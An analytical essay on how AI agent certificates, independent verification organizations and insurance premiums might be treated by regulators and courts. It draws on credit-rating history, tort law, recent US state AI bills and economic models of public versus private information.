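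Faisal (2026) reports in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* that the chair of the Energy Committee said that month that the bill would no longer advance. Its sponsors have not given up, and on November 19 Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Faisal writes that the revised outline adds corrective orders for serious risks that a developer has not addressed. He also expects Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterm elections, to replace the committee chairs in January. The rules on choosing and paying IVOs could therefore still change.

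### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has enacted the country's first requirement for yearly independent audits of large AI developers, in a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits do not start until January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

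As under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own assessor. But a compliance audit is narrower than an IVO's assessment. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, while an IVO would also have to decide whether those were the right tests. A compliance audit is easier to do honestly and easier for officials to check, but a developer with a weak safety plan can pass by following it.

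The FRONTIER Act may displace the Illinois law, because it would stop states from imposing their own rules on audits of catastrophic AI risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the Illinois law among the bill's targets, along with similar laws in California and New York. Illinois developers would face the federal bill's compliance audit instead.

### Does any regulator trust a low premium?

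No regulator appears to treat a low AI insurance premium as evidence that a system is safe. The FRONTIER Act does not mention insurance. CSIS points out that the main AI guidance from American insurance regulators, adopted in 2023, covers insurers' own use of AI, not the systems their customers run.

Governments have required insurance for a century without treating its price as a measure of safety. Massachusetts made drivers carry liability insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. A reckless driver who pays three times the usual premium satisfies the law as well as a careful one. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have liability cover so that somebody can pay for a spill. Such a requirement can be a powerful condition of doing business even if nobody treats the policy as a safety rating. Iran's oil exports fell sharply in 2012 after American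 and European sanctions cut its tankers off from liability cover.

Allen has suggested that an insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to charge less for certified systems, which is closer to relying on premiums. The discount could give developers a reason to seek certification, and it might be justified if certified systems cause fewer claims.

Alabama similarly requires insurers to charge less for wind cover on houses that meet FORTIFIED, a building standard from a research institute that insurers fund. After Hurricane Sally in 2020, researchers found that certified houses had far fewer claims than others in the storm's path. They could make that comparison because one storm tested thousands of houses on the same day, and nobody is likely to get a comparison like it for catastrophic AI failures. If a commissioner encouraged a similar discount for AI before there was any claims record,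 the lower premium would reflect the commissioner's trust in the certificate rather than the insurer's experience.

Readers could then count the same evidence twice. The certificate in the earlier example should raise a buyer's estimate that an agent is safe from 50% to 75%. If the buyer also sees a low premium and treats it as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, the estimate rises to 90%. But if the insurer cut the price only because of the certificate, the estimate should stay at 75%.

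A commissioner would also have limited influence for now because most new AI cover comes from surplus-lines insurers, which largely set their own prices.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

The history of credit ratings after 2008 suggests that if officials come to rely on private AI safety judgments, they will find it hard to stop. In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave federal agencies a year to review their regulations and required them to replace any reliance on credit ratings with standards of their own (Section 939A).

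The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which began using credit ratings in regulation in 1931, changed its rules in 2012 to require national banks to decide for themselves whether a borrower can probably pay. A bank may consult a rating but may not rely on it alone. Congress told the SEC in 2010 to remove ratings from its rules. The SEC took them out of its capital rule for securities dealers at the end of 2013 and out of its main rule for money-market funds in 2015, and it was still removing them from another trading rule in June 2023.

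The work took so long partly because each rule needed a substitute for ratings. An examiner can easily check whether a bond is rated BBB, but under a standard such as "adequate capacity to pay", an examiner who disagrees with a bank has to argue about the borrower. Mandel gives another reason. Funds and insurers use ratings to judge their bonds, but savers and regulators also use them to judge the funds and insurers. Even if a large investor does its own research, outsiders may be unable to tell whether that research is any good.

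Mandel defends the ratings, too. He points out that even among the mortgage securities and CDOs the agencies rated in 2006, those with higher grades defaulted less often over the next ten years. This supports the order of the grades, but a rule that sets capital by grade works only if the losses at each grade are also roughly as small as the regulator assumed.

The 2010 stoppage in asset-backed securities, which are built from car loans, credit-card debt and similar debts, happened because Congress made rating agencies liable for ratings in offering documents but overlooked the SEC rule that still required them there. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. Ford Motor Credit, which raises money for car loans by selling these securities, asked for relief, and the SEC's staff agreed not to enforce the disclosure rule for six months. In November 2010 they extended the promise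 indefinitely.

Investors kept asking for ratings, and sellers kept buying them but left them out of the offering document. Congress had tried to make the agencies liable for their ratings, but the ratings carried no more liability than before. Officials gave way within days because otherwise a market for consumer loans would have closed, two years after a financial crisis. They could face the same choice over AI if hospitals and banks came to depend on certain systems and the only verifier permitted to check them then withdrew.

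### What replaced ratings for insurers' mortgage securities

State insurance regulators moved away from credit ratings before Congress did. By 2009 life insurers held many mortgage securities that the rating agencies had downgraded to junk, and under the old rules they would have needed much more capital to keep them. The NAIC, the regulators' association, replaced the ratings for these securities with loss estimates from investment firms. It hired Pimco to assess securities backed by home loans, and a year later hired BlackRock to assess those backed by commercial property loans. Because the regulators chose the firms, sellers of the securities could no longer shop for a favorable assessment.

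The new rule compared the expected payment on a security with its book value, meaning its value in the insurer's accounts. The table shows how this worked for a security that originally promised $100 but had an expected payment of $70 under the model. The capital charges are those for life insurers at the time, before adjustments for tax and diversification.

| Book value | Expected loss from book value | Capital charge | Capital required |
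|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30% | 30% | $30.00 |
| $80 | 12.5% | 10% | $8.00 |
| $70 | 0% | 0.4% | $0.28 |

This made some sense. An insurer that has written a security down to $70 has already absorbed the expected loss, but the security's rating does not reflect that. Under the old system, the insurer would still have had to hold capital equal to 23% of the book value, or $16.10, if the security was rated CCC.

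But capital is supposed to cover losses that are worse than expected. Suppose the security is equally likely to pay $100 or $40, which averages $70. An insurer that values it at $70 has a 50% chance of losing $30 and holds only 28 cents of capital to cover that loss.

Bo Becker and Marcus Opp's *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (2013) found that insurers needed about $3.7 billion of capital for these securities in 2012, when the old system would have required about $19.4 billion. Kathleen Hanley and Stanislava Nikolova's *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (2021) also found that the change reduced the capital insurers had to hold. In later work with Farzad Saidi, Becker and Opp found that insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, and that they crowded out other investors in new, riskier mortgage securities.

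The regulators had fixed the conflict of interest that most critics of ratings complained about, but insurers still ended up with a much thinner capital cushion, mainly because of how the rule used the estimates rather than who had made them. The FRONTIER Act could fail in a similar way if the Under Secretary set the minimum requirements for safety plans too low, since even a perfectly independent IVO would then do little good.

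### How ratings came back

In March 2020, as the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds to keep credit flowing. It had to say within days which companies qualified, and it used credit ratings. A company generally needed an investment-grade rating as of March 22, or at least two if it had several ratings. In April the Fed extended eligibility to companies that had been investment grade on that date but had since fallen slightly below it, including Ford, which S&P had downgraded on March 25.

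The Fed does not seem to have broken the law, because Section 939A applies to agencies' regulations and these were the terms of an emergency programme. Mandel counts the episode in favour of ratings, because they gave the Fed a common standard when it had to act quickly. He is right that the Fed had no obvious alternative. Ten years after Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings, no public body had built an assessment of thousands of companies that the Fed could use within a week.

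The NAIC still uses ratings for most other bonds, which has led to a new dispute. An insurer that buys a privately arranged loan can often get a "private letter rating", which the agency shows only to the borrower and certain investors. The rating determines how much capital the insurer needs. By the NAIC's count, insurers held 2,850 securities with such ratings in 2019 and 8,152 in 2023.

The NAIC's own analysts had also graded 109 of these securities, and the private ratings were almost three notches higher on average. (A notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB-.) This sample probably exaggerates the problem, because insurers have the most reason to seek a private rating for a security that the NAIC's analysts have graded low. But a three-notch difference can greatly change how much capital an insurer needs. A life insurer with $100 million of bonds rated BBB- needs about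 $2.2 million of capital for them before adjustments, and would need about $6 million if they were rated BB-.

Since January 2026 the NAIC's analysts have been able to challenge a rating that they think is at least three notches too high. Insurers had resisted this, arguing that a small office should not overrule a federally registered agency without a transparent process. Their objection has some merit, since the analysts can be wrong too. But the public cannot see a private letter rating, so competitors, journalists and academics cannot check it as they can an ordinary one. If the NAIC's analysts could not challenge it either, hardly anyone without a stake in the loan could.

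The NAIC could take this power back because it still employed analysts who graded bonds themselves. An AI regulator that had relied on IVOs from its first day would have no such staff. Legislators can at least force themselves to reconsider by setting an end date. Connecticut's made its IVO programme a pilot that ends in 2030, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act sets no end date.

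## How courts would treat premiums and certificates

Courts usually see a certificate after an injured person has sued and the vendor offers it as proof of having been careful, whereas regulators have to decide how far to trust one before anything goes wrong. American courts would probably not let jurors hear about a low premium. They would usually allow a certificate as evidence, but jurors could still decide that the vendor had been careless. Legislators have begun to change the rules for certificates, and a bill in Ohio would give the most protection to companies that hold one.

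### Why jurors would rarely hear about a premium

Federal courts follow the United States Code's *Rule 411* (2013), which bars evidence that a person "was or was not insured against liability" to prove negligence or other wrongdoing. Careful and careless people both buy insurance, and the committee that drafted the rule called the inference from insurance to fault, and its converse, "tenuous". It worried more that jurors would decide cases on improper grounds, for example by awarding more money because an insurer would pay. Most injury suits go to state courts, but many states have similar rules. The official *Rule 411 Commentary* in the Hawaii Revised Statutes is firmer than the federal one, and finds "no logical basis" for inferring negligence or its absence from insurance.

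Rule 411 does not mention premiums, so a vendor could argue that it is relying on an insurer's judgement that its agent is low-risk, and not on the mere fact that it has a policy. This is a better argument than pointing to the policy alone, because a price can contain some information about safety. It would probably still fail, because jurors cannot hear the price without learning that the vendor is insured, and the vendor would be using the price to show that it was not negligent, which is the purpose the rule forbids.

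The vendor would face other obstacles even if a judge accepted the argument. Judges can exclude evidence that is likely to confuse jurors or waste time, and the lawyers could spend a day explaining what a premium reflects besides safety. A premium is also an opinion the insurer formed out of court, so the vendor might have to call the underwriter to testify.

Rule 411 does let courts admit evidence of insurance for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased. *Posttape Associates v. Eastman Kodak Company* (Judge Weis, 1976) is an unusual example. A film company sued Kodak over scratched film that had ruined a documentary. Kodak said that people in the trade knew it would only replace defective film, and it wanted to show that the film company had bought insurance against such defects. The trial judge kept this evidence from the jury, and the appeals court ordered a new trial,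 partly because the purchase was relevant to whether the film company knew of the custom. But the court also noted that both sides were businesses and that the injury was unlikely to stir emotions, which would not be true of a case brought by a badly hurt tenant.

A tenant might use the same exception. Suppose an insurer declined to cover an agent and warned the vendor in writing that the agent mishandled emergency calls. The tenant could not use the refusal to prove carelessness, but the judge might admit the warning, perhaps with the references to insurance removed, to show that the vendor knew about the problem.

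Insurance also affects cases in ways that jurors never see. Federal procedure requires a defendant to show the plaintiff any policy that might pay the judgment, so the plaintiff's lawyer will usually know the policy limit before discussing a settlement. Judges also consider insurance when they make new law. In an article on tort law, Abraham and Sharkey identify important opinions in which judges cited the availability of liability insurance when expanding or limiting liability. A judge deciding whether AI vendors should owe a new duty may care whether vendors can buy cover, but that is a question about the insurance market, not about how safe a particular agent is.

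### Why a certificate counts but does not settle the case

A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would and someone is harmed as a result. Jurors often judge what is reasonable partly by what others in the same business do. Meeting a common standard is therefore evidence of care, but not conclusive evidence.

The classic authority is *The T. J. Hooper*, a shipping case that Judge Hand (1932) decided. In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The radio station at Arlington had broadcast a warning of worse weather, but the tugs missed it because the only radio sets on board were the crew's own and did not work. With working sets, they could have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, as four other tows did.

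The tugs' owner could point out that only one tug line supplied radios. *The T.J. Hooper*, Whitney's abridgement of the case for economics students, reproduces Judge Hand's answer. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He held that courts must decide what is required, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A good radio was cheap and fairly reliable, so the owner was liable.

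A certificate such as AIUC-1 puts a vendor in a somewhat better position than the tugs' owner, because the vendor met a written standard and an outside party tested its agent. Jurors may well find that persuasive, but they can also decide that the standard was too weak or that the vendor should have done something the standard did not require.

Hand's reasoning can also count against certified companies. He wrote that when some tug companies have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say "that they were right, and the others too slack". If a few landlords test their agents on emergency calls and the rest rely on a badge, an injured tenant can cite those tests as evidence against the others.

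Courts may also read certificates more carefully than buyers do. A tenant's lawyer has an incentive to find every gap, and can demand the full audit report, ask who paid for it, and question the auditor under oath about what the tests covered.

### An injury by a certified agent

Suppose one of the property firm's tenants calls at 2 a.m. and says that her carbon monoxide alarm keeps sounding and she has a headache. The agent treats the alarm as a low-battery warning and books a repair for the morning. She suffers brain damage and sues the firm and the vendor for $900,000. The agent is certified, but the certification tests covered data leaks, false statements and malicious instructions, not alarm calls.

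Her claim against the property firm depends on what a reasonable landlord would have checked. In a later barge case, in 1947, Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a $3,000 test would have revealed the fault, and an agent that hasn't had the test has a 1% chance each year of causing such an injury. The expected harm is 1% of $900,000, or $9,000, so the firm should have paid for the test. If the certifier had already tested alarm calls thoroughly and cut the chance to 0.1%, the expected harm would be only $900, and the firm could reasonably have relied on the certificate.

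To win, the plaintiff must persuade jurors that the vendor was more likely than not careless. Suppose that after hearing all the other evidence, they think there is a 70% chance that it was. If they then learn that the vendor holds a certificate earned by 90% of careful vendors and 30% of careless ones, they should lower their estimate to about 44%, and she loses. But if her lawyer shows that nobody tested alarm calls, the certificate is hardly relevant to this kind of carelessness, so the estimate should stay near 70% and she wins.

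Jurors won't do this arithmetic, but the example shows why the two sides are likely to argue mainly about the scope of a certificate at trial. The tenant also doesn't have to explain why the AI model made its mistake, because she can point to a test that people should have run but didn't.

### What Connecticut lets jurors hear

The Connecticut General Assembly passed its pilot programme for independent verification organizations (IVOs) twice in 2026. The second version is section 47 of *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (Public Act 26-100, 2026). It takes effect on October 1, 2027, and the pilot ends on March 31, 2031. According to the Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), this version repeals and replaces the first, whose pilot was to end in June 2030.

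Under section 47, a court may admit evidence of an IVO's verification only in a private suit for personal injury or property damage, and only if the suit concerns a harm or risk within the scope the state approved. In a suit over a missed emergency, the vendor could tell jurors that an IVO had verified its model if the approved scope covered missed emergencies, but not if it covered only data leaks.

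The section does not create a presumption in the vendor's favour in these private suits, so jurors would weigh the verification like any other evidence. The vendor mainly benefits from knowing in advance that the jury can consider it. If the state's attorney general brought an enforcement action over the same call, the verification would be inadmissible.

A company loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, materially misrepresented something to the IVO, or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. The tenant's lawyer therefore has a reason to allege recklessness early, and the judge may have to form a view on the allegation before deciding what the jurors can hear. The drafting is also slightly careless, because the misconduct clause, read literally, cancels the whole rule for these companies, including the ban on using verification against the state. The Office of Legislative Research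 reads the clause as making the evidence inadmissible, which is surely what legislators meant.

The limit to injury and property damage excludes the mistakes that the property firm's agent is most likely to make. A tenant who pays an extra month's rent because the agent gave the wrong notice period has lost only money. As worded, section 47 would keep an IVO's verification out of that tenant's suit. The section covers only evidence from IVOs, so it would not exclude an AIUC-1 certificate unless an approved IVO had issued it. A vendor might therefore be able to use a purely private certificate in more cases than one from a state-approved body.

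Section 47 refers throughout to AI models without defining them, which may also cause trouble because the vendor sells an agent built on a model that another company probably made. Verifying the underlying model would show little about how the vendor had set up the agent to handle alarms. An IVO must also have procedures for reassessing a model when its use or deployment changes materially, so the tenant could ask whether answering emergency calls was such a change.

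### Ohio's presumption against liability

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would create a presumption that a company is not liable for an injury if a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) had verified its model or application against the risk that caused the injury. If the IVO's licence covers only a particular market, the product must also be in that market. Verification would be voluntary.

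The tenant could rebut the bill's presumption only by proving that the defendant did something on a fixed list and that this conduct was a proximate cause of her injury. Ordinary negligence is not on the list, which includes reckless or intentional misconduct, misleading the IVO, hiding new risks or known weaknesses from it, breaking a condition of the verification, and ignoring a correction that it ordered.

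She would need "clear and convincing" evidence of both, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". The table assumes that an IVO had verified the agent against missed emergencies and that each failure caused the injury.

| What the tenant proves about the vendor | Ordinary negligence law | Connecticut | Ohio's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carelessly failed to test alarm calls | She wins | She wins | She loses |
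| More likely than not, it ignored a correction that the IVO ordered | She wins | She wins, and jurors do not hear about the verification | She loses |
| The evidence that it ignored the correction is clear and convincing | She wins | She wins, and jurors do not hear about the verification | She wins |

A vendor would keep its protection even if it skipped cheap alarm tests because nobody had told it to run them. This is close to the opposite of Hand's rule. If an inspector had verified the tugs' safety in storms without asking about radios, a law like this would probably have protected their owner. According to Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, an Ohio appeals court quoted Hand's rule in 1999 in litigation over a train derailment.

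The property firm might be even better protected than the vendor. The presumption seems to cover any defendant sued over an injury caused by a verified application, including a company that only uses it. But most of the listed grounds for overcoming the presumption concern dealings with the IVO, and the firm may never have dealt with the IVO. Unless the firm itself was reckless, the tenant might have no way to overcome the presumption.

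One reasonable argument for the bill is that verification is expensive, and more companies will pay for it if it protects them in court. If IVOs make agents much safer, fewer tenants will get hurt. But the presumption applies equally whether the IVO was strict or lenient, which gives verification some of the value of what Partnoy calls a regulatory licence. The state's attorney general would have to withdraw the licence of an IVO whose verified product caused a material harm of the kind the verification was meant to prevent, though the attorney general could first let the IVO correct the problem. Withdrawing the licence might protect later tenants but would not help a tenant who had already been injured.

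Ohio has not enacted the bill. A House committee held hearings on March 3 and 11, 2026, and Fathom, which promotes IVOs, testified in favour at the second, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. If the bill does not pass before the legislative session ends this month, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the presumption would affect very few cases in the near term.

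### How California dropped its legal shield

California considered a similar shield and rejected it. In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 offered "civil immunity" for harm caused by AI that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe the protection as a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and show that legislators later removed it.

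The bill became law on September 9, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and does not require any company to use one. In a suit over harm from AI, the fact that someone performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

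This is close to what a California judge would probably have done anyway. But the wording refers to an audit that took place, whether or not the company passed, so the tenant could also use it. If an auditor had warned the vendor about emergency calls, the audit might be her best evidence.

California also requires the agency to state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. Investors had accused the rating agencies of accepting fees that depended on the rating.

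### Who answers for a wrong certificate

If the tenant loses her suit against the vendor, or the vendor cannot pay, she may sue whoever certified the agent. Neither Connecticut's section nor Ohio's bill provides damages against an IVO that made a mistake, and the FRONTIER Act would block most suits against one after a catastrophe. She would have to rely on ordinary tort law, which compensates physical injuries more readily than lost money.

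People injured by certified products have sued the certifiers before. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware let a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sue Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved it. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping, whose seal of approval the shoes carried. Both rulings let the injured person try to prove that the certifier had been careless, but neither required the certifier to pay.

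Many American courts follow a rule that someone who carelessly performs a safety service for another can be liable to a third person who is hurt because someone relied on that service. The tenant never saw the agent's certificate, but the property firm did. If the tenant can show that the firm skipped its own test because of the certificate, she may have a claim against the certifier.

The same rule can apply to insurers. In 1964 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an insurer that had carelessly inspected a building site before a construction hoist fell with workers on it. Insurers argued that such verdicts would discourage them from inspecting, and Illinois and other states passed laws to protect them. An AI insurer could make the same argument, since it could avoid such suits by pricing from a questionnaire instead of testing the agent.

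Insurers also protect themselves in their contracts. Under a standard form for American business policies, the insurer's inspections relate only to insurability and the premium, and the insurer does not promise that conditions are safe. The form makes an exception for inspections that the law requires for certifying boilers, pressure vessels and elevators. This disclaimer may not bind an injured stranger who never signed the contract, but it is a good reason not to treat an insurer's inspection as a safety guarantee.

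### The rating agencies' defence

Investors who lost money on bad ratings found it harder to sue. Gass, Kim and Twiss explain in *The Changing Landscape For Credit Rating Agencies* that the agencies traditionally argued that ratings were opinions protected by the First Amendment. The agencies also pointed out that investors had no contract with them. Under the free-speech defence, an investor might have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the agency knew its statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

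Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley weakened that defence. The bank and other investors had bought notes, some rated AAA, from Cheyne, a fund that held mortgage securities and defaulted in 2007. According to PLANADVISER's *Judge Rejects Free Speech Shield for Credit Raters*, the investors alleged that the agencies received more than three times their usual fees, and only if they gave the desired ratings.

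In September 2009 Judge Shira Scheindlin refused to dismiss the fraud claims. She accepted that free speech generally protects ratings an agency publishes to everyone, but not those it gives to a select group of investors, as Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings* recounts. She also held that an investor can challenge an opinion if the speaker "does not genuinely and reasonably believe it" or it has no basis in fact.

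Under her distinction, a certifier of AI agents might have more protection for the public badge on a vendor's website than for the audit report, which the vendor may give only to serious buyers, even though the badge misleads more easily. But the certifier could not call every claim an opinion. "This agent is safe enough for tenants" may be an opinion, but "this agent passed 5,835 tests" is a statement of fact that a court can check.

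The ruling also matters to sellers who pass on someone else's judgement. Morgan Stanley argued that the ratings were the agencies' statements, not its own. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Morgan Stanley Can Be Sued over Moodys S&P Ratings*, Scheindlin rejected this argument because the bank had conveyed inaccurate ratings while omitting non-public facts. A vendor that displays a certificate after learning that its agent now fails the tests could face a similar claim.

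The investors had won only the right to continue the case. In June 2010 Scheindlin refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone who had bought the notes, according to Davis Polk (2010), the law firm that represented Morgan Stanley. The agencies kept disputing that they owed investors a duty of care. In *Ratings Agencies Motion for Reconsideration* (2012), a brief in a related case, they cited three recent decisions in their favour and objected to a duty towards an "indeterminate group" of thousands of institutions. The parties settled both cases in 2013, so no jury decided whether the ratings were fraudulent or careless.

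Local councils in New South Wales, Australia, bought complex notes that Standard & Poor's (S&P) had rated AAA, and lost more than 90% of their money within about two years. In the Bathurst case, named after one of the councils, Justice Jayne Jagot ruled in 2012 that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes that rating. S&P had taken a key figure for market volatility from the bank that designed the notes, without checking it. An appeals court upheld the judgment against S&P in 2014.

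S&P had no contract with the councils and argued that its rating was only an opinion. The courts held that it still had to take reasonable care in rating the product, because it knew that investors like the councils would rely on the rating. A certifier that accepted a vendor's own test results unchecked would face a similar risk of liability in an Australian court. In the United States it would have a better chance of escaping liability for purely financial losses, because many American courts are reluctant to hold a professional liable to a large group of strangers for a careless mistake.

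American governments had more success when they challenged what S&P had said about itself. The Justice Department sued in 2013, alleging that S&P had falsely claimed its ratings were independent and objective. S&P called these claims "puffery", vague sales talk that nobody should take literally, but the judge let the case proceed. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts acknowledging that business concerns had affected some decisions about its rating models.

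The government needed to show only that S&P had misdescribed how it worked, not what the right rating would have been, and internal emails could supply that evidence. Weil's proposed liability for insurers' false risk assessments would likewise be easiest to enforce against an insurer that described tests it never ran. S&P's parent company could afford to pay $1.375 billion, but a start-up that certifies AI agents probably could not, so a buyer who hopes to recover losses from a certifier has reason to ask how much insurance the certifier itself carries.

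## How a public signal can displace independent scrutiny of autonomy

The worry about insurance signals depends on its fourth premise, that people examine a system less because a signal exists. A buyer, regulator or court may overrate a certificate, but the damage is limited if somebody still tests the agent and monitors how it uses its powers. Economists have shown how sensible people can rely too heavily on information that everyone shares. Most of the evidence on whether they also stop collecting their own information comes from mortgage lending.

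### Leaning on what everyone can see

Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) models people who want to judge something correctly but also want their judgement to be close to everyone else's. Buyers of AI agents plausibly want both. If an agent goes wrong, a manager can more easily defend having chosen the same certified product as the rest of the industry than having chosen an unknown product because it did well in the firm's own tests.

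Everyone in the model sees one public signal, such as a certificate, and each person also has a private one, such as the results of their own tests. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its errors, so a more precise signal tends to be closer to the truth. Let α be the precision of the public signal, β the precision of each private signal, and r the strength of the wish to match others, between 0 and 1. Someone who cared only about being right would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). When people also want to match each other, and each responds sensibly to the rest, the weight is

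α / (α + β(1 − r)).

If α = β = 1, this weight is 0.50 when r is 0, 0.67 when r is 0.5, and 0.83 when r is 0.8. The public signal gets extra weight because it helps people predict what others will do. Suppose the certificate points to one serious mistake per 1,000 calls, and the property firm's own tests, which it knows are equally reliable, point to five. The best estimate is three, but with r at 0.8, the firm will act as if the rate were about 1.7.

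Matching others does nothing for the group as a whole in this model, because one person's gain from it is another's loss. What matters to the group is how far people's decisions are from the truth. The average squared error is

[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²,

and a more precise public signal makes this error larger if

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The table shows the error when β = 1 and r = 0.75.

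| Precision of the public signal (α) | Average squared error | Error if people cared only about being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A better public signal always helps people who ignore what others think, but when people want to match each other, a weak public signal leaves them worse off than having none, because they all repeat its errors.

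Svensson (2006) replied, in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, that the harmful case is rare. The right-hand side of the condition is positive only if r is above one half, and it is never more than 1/8. So improving a public signal does harm only if each person's private information is more than eight times as precise as the signal. If the public signal is at least as precise as the private ones, people are better off having it. Svensson had central banks in mind, which spend far more on economic data than any single firm. Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but noted that when r is close to 1, a public signal must be nearly as precise as the private ones to be better than none.

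On many questions about AI agents, Svensson's point favours certificates, because AIUC runs thousands of attacks and a property firm would probably run a few dozen. But a certificate that is precise on some questions can be nearly useless on others. When a firm estimates how often an agent misreads its leases, precision grows in proportion to the number of relevant tests. The 300 calls that the firm could replay itself would give an estimate more than eight times as precise as a certificate based on 37 or fewer relevant tests. A certifier that has never seen the leases may have run no relevant tests, in which case the firm should ignore the certificate on that question, but the badge doesn't show whether this is so.

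Morris, Shin and Tong also showed that Svensson's result can change when public and private signals share the same errors. In their example, a central bank can sometimes do more good by leaving out a source that people's private information already reflects, even though its announcement becomes less precise. This applies fairly well to AI testing. If the certifier and the buyer generate their attacks with the same AI model, they will probably miss the same failures, and the buyer will take the matching results as confirmation.

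James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the case against public information is considerably stronger when the central bank also acts on the economy directly. All of these papers are about monetary policy, and nobody has measured r for people who buy AI agents. The papers show that people can rely too much on a public signal without being foolish, but they can't show how common this is.

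### When people stop collecting their own information

In Morris and Shin's model, private information is free, and everyone keeps receiving it but gives it too little weight. A property firm in that position still has its own test results to consult after an accident, unlike a firm that never tested. Morris and Shin remark at the end of their paper that if private information is costly, people will have less reason to acquire it, since they will use it less.

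A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a buyer who cares only about accuracy loses an amount equal to the expected squared error, 1/(α + β), and that each unit of its own testing costs c. The cheapest combination of error and testing is at

β = 1/√c − α,

or at no testing if that is negative. If c is 0.01, the buyer wants a total precision of 10. Without a certificate, it buys 10 units of testing. With a certificate worth 6 units it buys 4, and with one worth 10 or more it buys none. Each unit of public precision displaces exactly one unit of the buyer's own.

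So far the buyer is as well informed as before and has spent less. It loses out when the certificate does not cover the failure in question. If the buyer assumes that the certificate is worth 6 units on refunds, but AIUC never tested refunds, then the buyer has only its own 4 units of information about them. Its expected squared error on refunds is at best 0.25, compared with 0.10 if there had been no certificate. Thousands of buyers could make this mistake at once because they all read the same certificate.

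Sellers can cut back on scrutiny too. *Securitization, Ratings, and Credit Supply* (Daley, Green and Vanasco, 2018) models banks that know more about their loans than investors do. Without ratings, a bank with good loans keeps a share of them to show that it trusts them. When ratings are informative, it keeps less, and when they are accurate enough, it may sell everything. A bank that keeps nothing has less to lose from a bad borrower, and so less reason to check. In this model, ratings can displace the bank's own checks because they are accurate, so the effect does not depend on careless rating agencies.

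The nearest equivalent for an AI vendor is a promise to pay for its agent's mistakes out of its own money. If a badge wins customers just as well, the vendor may drop the promise and then have less reason to keep looking for mistakes.

### What lenders and investors stopped checking

The economist Manuel Adelino tested in 2009 whether investors in mortgage securities knew anything that the ratings left out. If they did, they should have demanded higher yields on the securities that later did badly. Among securities with the same rating below AAA, those with higher yields at issue did tend to perform worse. But yields did not predict later performance among AAA securities, which made up most of the market by value.

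Adelino's result shows that AAA prices held little extra information, as one would expect if AAA investors had stopped studying the loans. But they may never have studied them, or they may have thought the layers beneath them would absorb any plausible loss, so that research wasn't worth the money. The result also doesn't show how much research investors would have done if nobody had rated the securities.

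Investors had some reason for this trust. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, studied deals from 2001 to 2007 and found that riskier pools of mortgages received a smaller share of high ratings. But rating standards declined between 2005 and mid-2007. An investor who checked the ratings in 2003, found them informative and stopped checking would have missed the change. Buyers of AI agents could make the same mistake if the first certificates prove reliable and later ones, issued to many more vendors, do not.

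The best-known evidence that lenders themselves became less careful is in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009). Investors were much more willing to buy a subprime loan if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. Borrowers who score 619 and 621 are almost identical, so they should have defaulted at about the same rate if lenders had checked them equally carefully. But among loans with little proof of income, those just above 620 defaulted roughly 10% to 25% more often than those just below. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders checked less carefully when they knew they could sell the loan easily.

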